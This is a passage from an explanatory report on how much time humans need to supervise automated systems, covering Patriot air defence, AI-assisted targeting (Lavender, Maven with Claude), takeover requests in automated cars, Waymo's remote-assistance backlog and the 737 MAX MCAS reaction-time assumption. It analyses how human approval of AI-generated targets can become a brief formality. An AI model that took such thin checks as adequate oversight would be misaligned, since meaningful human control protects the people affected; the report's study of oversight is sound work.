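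The Army later added a feature, Weapon Safe, that requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes it as having the same effect as launchers on standby "but without the downside". Under Weapon Safe, the order to bring launchers to ready should not have fired a missile by itself, though the operators might still have approved the launch because they believed the target was real. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did choose to fire, a consent requirement would not have prevented the shootdown.

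The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. More control helps only if the operator can learn something before the time to respond runs out, so the Board's other proposals are at least as important. It wanted the Pentagon to repair the identification system, improve the data available to each battery, and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. These measures reduce the number of false targets or make them quicker to recognise, without giving a real missile more time to reach its target.

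British commanders asked for similar changes. They wanted every crew to test its aircraft's identification equipment with a controller after takeoff, and a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail. The Tornado's crew could have followed a procedure for aircraft without working identification, but they did not know that theirs had failed. A check after takeoff could have revealed the fault while there was still far more than a minute to deal with it.

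Hawley's team thought training was just as important. They recommended that operators work through hard cases that required critical thinking instead of repeating drills. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not made the training much longer. Crews also changed jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

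*Machine Failing* argues that the best opportunity to improve human supervision of Patriot came during development, and it recommends involving operators throughout that process. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, completed most of the design before soldiers tested whether they could operate the system, and by then fundamental changes were too expensive. Designers who had watched crews struggle with 15-second decisions could have built in better displays or more places to intervene, although user testing could not have given crews more time before a ballistic missile arrived.

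### Planning strikes with less time

Military planners also use automation that helps only on request. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) had people plan missile strikes by matching available missiles to missions. The researchers increased the time pressure by changing the time requirements towards the end of the task, and expected people to rely more on the automation to cope with the extra work.

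Participants used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. They seem to have kept much the same approach and used the tool more within it, rather than handing the whole problem over to it. Their strategies could still have changed by too little for the experiment to detect.

Planners can call the automation more often without showing automation bias, because they may examine each suggestion closely or ask for several and compare them. To find out whether supervision had worsened, researchers would have to include faulty suggestions and count how many the planners accepted. The experiment also differs from a Patriot battery in automatic mode, because a planner who ignored the tool would get no help from it.

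Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. One gave planners detailed information and did only simple filtering, while the other used graphics and a search algorithm that narrowed the options. Military personnel said the detailed display was too much work, but the graphical one did not show enough for them to understand the problem completely. A hurried planner is likely to prefer the quicker graphical display, and would then have less information for spotting a bad match.

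### Target lists and 20-second reviews

Officers who approve targets from a list have less time to review each one when the list is longer. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants as potential targets during the war in Gaza. Intelligence officers told him anonymously that they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

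The two accounts disagree about what the software did and how carefully people checked it. The 20-second figure comes from officers' memories rather than from recorded times for a whole set of reviews. The independent examination that the rule required may not have taken place, and the few officers who described their work may not have been typical.

If the officers' account is accurate, the content of the check is as worrying as its length. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that the system has wrongly marked a woman, but it can't reveal that the system has marked a civilian man, however long the officer spends on it. To catch that mistake, a reviewer would need to look at the evidence linking the person to an armed group.

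A more careful review takes far more labour. One person could review 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each, but would need about 83 hours at five minutes each. To give the same list five-minute reviews, an army must have 15 times as many reviewers or accept that some targets will wait. Waiting may be reasonable for a fixed building but much harder to accept for a person or vehicle that will soon move.

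Approving a strike also requires more than identifying the target. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British practice a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or lead local people to stop cooperating with the attacker. The policy adviser has no fixed rule to apply, so software that finds and ranks targets faster does not much reduce the time needed for this judgment.

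Summers reports that the United States used the Maven Smart System, built by the defence contractor Palantir, in its war with Iran in 2026. The system ran Anthropic's AI model Claude and helped generate and prioritise targets at a pace that would have been inconceivable five years earlier. This account documents AI's role in preparing targets, but it does not show that AI chose any particular target that US forces hit, or that a hurried review caused any particular mistake.

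The pace of the campaign does not show how long the reviews took either. If a system proposes ten times as many targets, commanders can cut the time for each one, assign more reviewers, or leave most of the proposals unused. Applying the 20-second figure from Gaza to this campaign would therefore be a guess. To establish the actual review times, an investigator would need records of when each officer opened a proposed target, what evidence they looked at, and when they approved it.

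Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their warning did not include a measurement of the reviews during the war.

The Secretary of War has called for the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed", according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) by ARI, an American advocacy group. The phrase refers to the pace of adoption and doesn't specify how long reviewing a target should take. ARI wants Congress to require by law a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions.

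Patriot's history suggests that such a law would have to be specific. Hawley writes that automated air defences had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Officials and developers said they met it even when they had done little more than put somebody at the control station. A legal minimum could fail in the same way if it required a person's approval without also requiring that the person have enough time and evidence to refuse.

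## Drivers asked to take back control, and driverless cars that wait for help

The United Nations rules for automated cars are more exact than the vague requirement for human control of air defences. They normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself.

Drivers need time to take back control because they may not be watching the road. Under *conditional automation*, the car steers, brakes and monitors the traffic while the driver reads or watches a film. The driver must take over when the car issues a *takeover request*, for example because the lane markings have disappeared.

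### From the warning to the first manoeuvre

A takeover usually begins with a sound and a symbol on the dashboard. The driver looks up, puts down whatever they were holding, and moves their hands and feet back to the controls. This part can be quick, with the driver's eyes on the road within a second and both hands on the wheel within two.

Understanding the scene takes longer. The driver has to find out why the car issued the request, how fast it is going and where the other vehicles are, including those behind. The driver needs this information to choose sensibly between braking, changing lanes and carrying on. Before changing lanes, the driver also has to check the mirror and look over their shoulder.

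Researchers usually measure the time from the request to the first deliberate use of the brake or steering wheel. By this measure, a driver who wrenches the wheel after two seconds without checking the next lane does better than one who looks, signals and moves over after four, even though the faster takeover is worse.

### Five seconds of warning against seven

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested BMW employees in a driving simulator. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and that they did not need to watch the road. The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while they worked on a distracting visual task.

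After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed a crash blocking the lane. At the same moment, the automated car issued a takeover request, either 5 or 7 seconds before it would hit the wreck. Participants could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was free. A separate group drove the same route manually and had no warning except the sight of the crash.

The table gives averages for the 28 participants analysed in the automated condition, and the last row gives those for the manual drivers. Peak acceleration combines braking and cornering forces, and a higher figure means the car came closer to losing its grip. The time left is the warning time minus the braking time.

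| Measure | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Time left when braking began | 2.9 s | 3.9 s |
| Peak acceleration, automated group | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual group | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with the shorter warning braked about a second sooner but still had a second less to avoid the crash. At 120 km/h, a driver who brakes 2.06 seconds into a 5-second warning is about 98 metres from the wreck and must slow at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time. A driver who brakes 3.10 seconds into a 7-second warning has 130 metres and needs to slow at only 4.3 m/s².

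Three drivers in the 5-second group stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free. Drivers with less time also made fewer mirror and shoulder checks. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a vehicle in the blind spot could have caused a second crash even with 7 seconds of warning.

The experiment is less conclusive about the two extra seconds than these figures suggest, because the difference in peak acceleration between the groups of 15 and 13 people was not statistically significant. The difference between automated and manual driving was much clearer. Manual drivers who had 5 seconds manoeuvred about half as hard as drivers taking over from automation who had 7, even though both groups had a little under 4 seconds left when they acted. The manual drivers had been following the traffic all along, while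 the others had to work out what it was doing after the warning. The manual group had only five people, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Drivers who could take their time

Emergencies show how quickly drivers can take over, but many takeovers will be routine, such as leaving a motorway at the planned exit. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control when they were under no time pressure.

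Twenty-six people travelled at 70 mph in a simulator. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a recorded voice told them either to resume control or that automation was available. They were to comply only when they felt safe. On one drive they monitored the road while the car was in control, and on another they read a magazine. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, his doctoral thesis, gives these times for resuming control:

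| Time to resume control | Watching the road | Reading a magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2.0 s | 3.2 s |
| Median | 4.6 s | 6.1 s |
| Slowest | 25.8 s | 21.0 s |
| Range covering the middle half of responses | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |

Reading a magazine added 1.5 seconds to the median response time, partly because drivers had to put the magazine down, but the slowest response came from a driver who had nothing to read. A long delay doesn't necessarily mean the driver missed the request, because the instructions allowed drivers to wait until the road ahead looked easy.

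The medians were well above the 2.5 seconds typical of earlier studies, most of which had tested emergencies. Eriksson reports that many experimenters had settled on a warning of about 7 seconds, apparently because early results, including those of Gold and colleagues, suggested that this was enough. But Gold and colleagues had still found harsher manoeuvres with 7 seconds' warning than in manual driving. In a University of Southampton account of the 2017 experiment, Eriksson warns that such a short warning could make drivers swerve or brake harshly during routine takeovers. Harsh manoeuvres may be acceptable to avoid a crash, but in a routine takeover they create a new danger.

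Drivers who had been reading also felt more pressed for time, although there was no deadline. Their median rating of time pressure was 8.5, compared with 3 when they had only watched the road. Eriksson suggests that they may not have known how long the car could keep driving without them. If so, displaying the time remaining might help drivers respond calmly when they have plenty of time.

The experiment probably made takeovers easier than they would be after an hour of automated driving, because participants expected a request within 45 seconds and had little chance to become absorbed in an article. Eriksson later repeated the procedure with 12 drivers in a Tesla on English motorways, with a safety driver beside them. He concluded that the simulator reproduced the general pattern of real takeovers, though this does not show that the times would be identical.

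### More time, slower reactions

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

In studies that compared a short time budget with a longer one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to act under the longer one. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they are motivated to respond. Someone with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat before taking over.

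This makes it harder to compare the time drivers need with the time they have, because the time they need partly depends on the time they have. An average reaction time of 2 seconds under a 5-second deadline mostly reflects how people behave when they must rush, so it does not show that 5 seconds is generous. Likewise, slower reactions under a longer deadline do not show that the extra time was wasted.

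Other factors had effects of similar size:

- **Holding a device** added an average of 1.33 seconds.
- **Having already done one takeover** in the experiment saved 1.00 second.
- **Adding a sound** to a purely visual request saved 1.41 seconds, although few studies tested this.

Designers can act on some of these findings. They can make a film on the dashboard screen stop when the request appears, but a driver using a phone would still be holding it. Drivers could also practise a takeover before they need one. Because experience helps, averages from experiments with repeated requests may understate how long a new owner's first takeover takes.

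Average takeover times are a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues found that when the average was longer, times usually varied more too (a correlation of 0.82). Some studies left out participants who never responded, which made drivers look faster than they were. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the analysis covered how quickly drivers took over, not how well. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend a safe time budget. Among the earlier reviews they summarise, one judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate.

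Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) concluded in *It's about time!* that earlier takeover requests enable safer responses to conflicts on the road. How early the request must come is still unsettled, because drivers and situations vary widely.

### Ten seconds, then a controlled stop

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without help from the driver. It allows them at speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If the car needs the driver, it must follow this sequence:

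1. The car issues a takeover request and turns off any entertainment on its built-in screens. It keeps driving, and may slow down, but normally does not stop.
2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning more insistent.
3. If the driver has still not taken over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began.
4. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill in the safest place it can reach, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². The driver can take over at any time during the manoeuvre.

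If the car or its automation fails severely, the car may begin the manoeuvre without waiting. It must also brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. Under these rules, it could not rely on the driver to avoid the wreck in Gold and colleagues' experiment, because it would reach the wreck long before the 10 seconds were over. A system can guarantee drivers a fixed time to respond only if it can drive safely for that long.

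For events it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver, to help prevent the longest delays. If the car hasn't detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the past 30 seconds, it must warn the driver. If the driver doesn't respond to the warning within 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. Leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the seat belt also triggers one.

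The ten-second minimum is in the version that took effect in January 2023, and two later changes reported by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, do not concern it. The change adopted in 2025 covered lane changes and the wording on restarting the engine (*Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments*, 2025). A UN working party supported the other change, on safety management, in September 2026.

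A further proposal could limit where the minimum applies. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems that regulators have approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving. Those systems would have to meet that regulation's requirements instead.

### How ten seconds compares with real drivers

Ten seconds is well above both of Eriksson's medians but below his slowest times. If the magazine readers' times followed the lognormal curve that nuclear analysts use for operators, with the median and middle range in the table, about 4% of their responses would take longer than 10 seconds. The true share may be higher, because one response took 21 seconds, which would be almost impossible on that curve in the roughly 300 takeovers that the readers made.

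That 4% does not predict what would happen on the road. Eriksson's drivers had no reason to hurry, and an insistent alarm would speed many of them up, but they were also awake, sober and expecting a request. No fixed number can cover every driver, just as the reaction times assumed in aircraft certification cannot cover every pilot.

What the car does when the driver fails to respond therefore matters as much as the length of the window. If 40 of 1,000 drivers missed the ten-second deadline and the automation then switched itself off, 40 cars would be travelling at motorway speed with nobody in control. Eriksson cites an experiment in which the automation disengaged without advance warning and drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control. At 70 mph, a car covers more than 300 metres in 10 seconds.

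Under the UN regulation, the same 40 cars would keep steering and begin to slow down. This default also gives late drivers extra time. The table assumes the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at a steady 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in the first 10 s | Braking time | Total time to standstill | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 4.2 s | 14.2 s | 201 m |
| 113 km/h (70 mph) | 313 m | 7.8 s | 17.8 s | 435 m |
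| 130 km/h | 361 m | 9.0 s | 19.0 s | 524 m |

A driver at 70 mph who responds after 14 seconds misses the deadline but still takes over a moving car. The slowest responses in both of Eriksson's conditions would have come after the car had stopped.

A longer window would let more slow drivers take over before the car began to brake. But if the driver had fainted, it would only keep the car travelling for longer in the situation that prompted the takeover request. The exact length of the window matters less if the car can reliably stop itself.

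Stopping has dangers of its own. If the car can't change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, it stops in its current lane, and the drivers behind must notice in time. As the name implies, the manoeuvre is meant to minimise risk without eliminating it. The risk is also calculated for one car at a time, and stopping looks much less safe when many cars do it in the same streets.

### The San Francisco power cut

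A robotaxi has no driver to take over. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that these cars generally stop and request remote assistance when they cannot determine what to do. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs "fleet response" agents who answer queries sent by its cars.

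On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point. Videos on social media showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then take turns to cross, but occasionally a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

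This time, so many lights failed that requests surged. Staff could not keep up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. By then, city officials were urging residents to stay off the roads. Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the power cut was the main cause of the gridlock. These statements could both be true even if the cars that got stuck caused serious disruption. Waymo's account omits the number of requests, the length of the waits and the number of staff on duty, so readers cannot calculate how often the checks failed.

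According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), a later city hearing revealed that at least three Waymo vehicles had directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. Waymo apologised for the disruption and said the surge had also delayed its answers to the hotline that emergency crews use to report a problem with a car.

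The hotline made the problem worse because it failed at the same time as the service it was meant to back up. Firefighters facing a blocked street needed a quick answer from Waymo just when its staff had the most requests to handle. City officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move disabled vehicles.

### The cost of waiting for an answer

Waymo's confirmation checks were a form of management by consent, and by default the cars kept waiting until someone responded. When a car is waiting at a junction, the delay itself can be the main harm.

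A backlog of requests could have caused the delay even if staff judged each one quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute and staff answer them almost at once. During a power cut, 30 arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will get its answer in about 8 minutes, although a worker still needs only 30 seconds to answer it.

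Even if the number of new requests then returned to normal, staff would need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog. On real streets, recovery could be slower because stuck cars obstruct other cars, which may then need help too. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) points out that some robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff might have needed to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

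A simple comparison shows when a check is worth the wait. Let p be the chance that a remote worker prevents a mistake, H the harm that the mistake would do, W the wait in minutes, and c the harm caused by each minute of blocking the road. Asking is worthwhile if

pH > cW.

When the wait rises from 30 seconds to 8 minutes, the check must be 16 times as valuable to justify the delay. The harm per minute also rises as traffic builds up, and sharply if an ambulance is behind the car. A rule that makes sense on an ordinary day can therefore become a bad one within minutes, even if the car's ability to cross the junction hasn't changed.

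Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". This fits Waymo's account, since the cars were following a policy that the company had chosen and had not adapted to the size of its fleet. Managers could have paused the service sooner, but the policy was also built into the cars' behavior, so different software could have produced fewer requests or moved waiting cars out of the way.

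Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It announced an update that alerts cars to regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, work with the mayor's team on preparedness and update its training for emergency crews, which more than 25,000 people had already received.

The update lets the cars decide for themselves more often in a situation that they had usually handled correctly, so staff will have fewer chances to stop a car that has misjudged a junction. This trade-off looks reasonable if the 7,000 crossings went as well as Waymo suggests, but the company would need to compare the cars' proposed choices with the staff's answers to know how many mistakes staff had been catching.

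Knowing about power cuts will not help with a surge caused by something else, such as an earthquake or a flood. For those, Waymo would need spare staff, a way to handle the most harmful blockages first, or a default action for cars that get no answer. For example, a car could wait one minute and then pull over if there is room. Waymo's account mentions no such time limit. The UN regulation requires a car to stop when its driver does not respond, but a robotaxi waiting for remote staff may already be stopped in the middle of the road. In that case, a safe default would have to get it moving.

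Missy Cummings, the George Mason University professor who also studied the overloaded Tomahawk operators, told Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. In San Francisco, the cars had to wait too long for people, so a useful rule might set a maximum waiting time and require companies to show that they can meet it when much of the fleet needs help at once. A rule modelled on the ten-second minimum for drivers would not address this problem.

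## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed reaction time of pilots

A car that follows the UN regulation starts to slow down if its driver does not respond within ten seconds. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function that acted without asking or informing the pilots and left them to correct it if it was wrong. During certification, Boeing assumed that pilots would do this within about four seconds. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

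The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor read much too high, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally.

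### One cycle of MCAS

Pilots could respond to MCAS by pulling back on the control column, which held the nose up only while they kept pulling. They could also press the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which reversed the stabiliser's movement so they no longer had to pull. On other 737s, pulling the column back also interrupts automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work even when the pilot was pulling back.

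Pressing the trim switches stopped MCAS immediately but also reset it. If the sensor still read too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the first crash, gives the timing of each cycle. In one cycle, MCAS ran for 6 seconds and moved the trim indicator from 6.2 units to 4.7. A unit is one degree of stabiliser movement, and a lower number means more nose-down trim. The captain trimmed the nose up for a total of 8 seconds, which returned the indicator to 6.3. About 5 seconds later, MCAS ran again for 7 seconds. This time the captain trimmed for only 6 seconds, which left the indicator at 5.6, so the next cycle began with the nose trimmed lower than before.

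### More than 20 cycles over the Java Sea

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning, and messages showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes, and then retracted them with no recorded discussion.

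MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The captain countered it each time and kept control, while the first officer worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed the aircraft over to the first officer without explaining how much he had been trimming. The table shows the first officer's last minute at the controls.

| Seconds after he took control | Automatic nose-down trim | His nose-up trim | Lowest indicator reading | His pull on the column |
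|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | – |
| 21 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 33 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 49 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |

Over these four cycles, the stabiliser moved 5.7 degrees nose-down, and the first officer trimmed back only about 0.6 degrees. The pull on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, although certification rules allow no more than 75, and only for a short time with both hands. The aircraft hit the sea with 189 people on board.

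### Undoing an action and stopping the next one

The first officer responded to every cycle, but his short presses undid little of the last movement, and each press reset MCAS so that it could activate again. The pilots had one control for undoing a movement and another for preventing the next.

| Control | Undoes the last movement | Stops MCAS from acting again |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | No, it only holds the nose up against it | No |
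| Electric trim switches | Yes, if the pilot holds them long enough | Only until five seconds after release |
| Cutout switches, which disconnect the trim motor | No | Yes |
| Trim wheel, which the pilot turns by hand | Yes | No |

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the evening before. They pulled back on the column within two or three seconds, but reached for the cutout switches only after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped by warning them that the aircraft was diving. The captain later reconnected the motor, saw the problem return almost immediately, and disconnected it for the rest of the flight. The crew trimmed by hand and landed safely in Jakarta.

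The crew's first reaction fitted Boeing's four-second assumption, but the decision that solved the problem took 55 times as long. 737 pilots learn to use the cutout switches to stop a *runaway stabiliser*, a fault that moves the stabiliser continuously. Whenever the pilots trimmed, MCAS stopped and paused for five seconds, so it did not look like the fault they had practised. KNKT adds that the noise of the shaking column could have masked the sound of the trim wheel turning.

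### The Ethiopian flight

On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 found the cutout switches much sooner but still lost control. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the sequence. MCAS first ran for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed its effect. He fully reversed the effect of the second activation, but not the remaining effect of the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

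This stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to fly level. The switches had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. According to *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an account on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, the engines stayed at takeoff thrust, and opposing the nose-down force became harder and eventually impossible. Rising speed makes such a problem worse because the force of the air on the tail grows with roughly the square of the speed, so flying 20% faster increases the force by about 44%.

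About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up trim inputs, which means the motor had power again. The crew may have reconnected it because they needed electric trim to relieve the force on the column. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

The order of the two corrections mattered. A crew that trimmed fully and then cut the power would have had a level aircraft and no further activations. The Ethiopian crew cut the power before trimming fully, which made the remaining error much harder to remove, and restoring the power let MCAS add to it.

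### Where the four seconds came from

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the figure to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on approving systems such as autopilots. According to KNKT, testers following this guidance should normally allow at least one second for a pilot to recognise a fault. In a climb or cruise, the pilot should then wait at least three more seconds before starting to recover.

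These delays are minimums, and they make sense as a way to stop test pilots, who know a fault is coming, from correcting it unrealistically fast. A successful test shows that an aircraft can survive a four-second response, but not that airline crews will respond that quickly. The House Committee reports that an international panel of aviation authorities looked for research behind the guidance and found none. The panel also noted that pilots in real accidents had sometimes taken much longer.

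Boeing's engineers tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. Pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the column grow heavier and watch the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this movement, so the column did not shake and no messages about airspeed or altitude appeared. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts could affect pilots' responses. Crews on all three flights had to work out which of several apparent faults to handle first, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

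The simulator tests may also have understated how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in March 2016 to improve handling at low speeds. KNKT found that Boeing had simulated a false activation only up to 0.6 degrees. According to the NTSB, pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator after the change and kept the same classification. Both accounts could be right if the reassessment did not include a false activation of the full 2.5 degrees.

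MCAS could rely on a single sensor partly because Boeing expected pilots to correct a false activation promptly. Based on that expectation, Boeing classified a false activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four grades. The next grade, "hazardous", would have required a more rigorous failure analysis and, generally, measurements from two sensors.

### What Boeing knew about slower responses

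Boeing had evidence in 2012 that four seconds was not enough for every pilot. In simulator sessions that year, one test pilot, helped by a colleague, dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switch and judged the result "catastrophic", the FAA's category for failures likely to kill several people. The same warning appeared in six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, which stated that a response slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic because the crew could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The House Committee found no sign that anybody had told the FAA, and Boeing could not find a record of sharing the documents.

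We can infer little about the slowest crews from a typical response time of four seconds. If four seconds were the median and response times had the same spread as in this report's first worked example, about 6% of crews would take longer than ten seconds. If extra alarms raised the median to six seconds, about 20% would. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why two test pilots could not establish that slow responses were rare enough.

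The ten-second deadline did not apply to the accident flights. The Lion Air captain first used electric trim about ten seconds after MCAS activated, and he kept control for several more minutes. The test pilots had been flying a tightening turn outside normal airline operations, and the test measured their response to a single movement of the stabiliser. The airline crews faced repeated movements, and the danger grew whenever a crew did not fully reverse one.

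Boeing's engineers discussed repeated MCAS activations in June 2016, after a test pilot noticed the system working against his trim inputs. One wrote that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not think it was a safety problem. Another said, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down if the sensor data were faulty. At a review meeting, Boeing decided against a redesign. It later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation no worse than a single one. They had assumed that pilots would fully reverse each movement before the next, and that errors would therefore not accumulate.

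### Crew actions, maintenance and official positions

Boeing defended the 2016 decision to the House Committee by saying that crews could manage repeated activations with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". The crew that landed in Jakarta showed that this was possible. KNKT also agreed that Boeing's assumptions, although they turned out to be wrong, were consistent with industry guidelines.

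The Lion Air crew could have done more. The first officer took over a minute to find and start reading a checklist that the airline expected pilots to locate quickly. His difficulty with checklists and aircraft handling was already in his training records. The crew did not declare an emergency, so the controller kept giving them new headings. But Boeing, with the FAA's agreement, had left MCAS out of the flight manual and pilot training, so the pilots were trying to diagnose a function they had never heard of.

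Maintenance failures left the aircraft with a faulty sensor. A repair company had most likely calibrated it wrongly, and investigators could not confirm that the engineer who installed it had tested it properly; the photographs he gave them showed a test on a different aircraft. After the previous evening's flight, the captain reported that the instruments disagreed but not that the column had shaken or that the crew had used the cutout switches, so the next crew had no record of what had solved the problem. An alert that the two sensors disagreed might have exposed the fault, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional display, which only about 20% of airlines had bought.

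Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add the symptoms of a false sensor reading to the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The order told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Boeing and the FAA also decided the software needed changing but judged that the risk did not justify further action in the meantime, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. An FAA review from early 2019, still unfinished when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, found that Boeing had complied with every requirement. The review also implied that the assumed reaction times were faulty. CBS News reports that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were incorrect.

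### The redesign and later certification

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. According to the House Committee, that version moved the stabiliser only once per activation, used at least two sensors and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the column.

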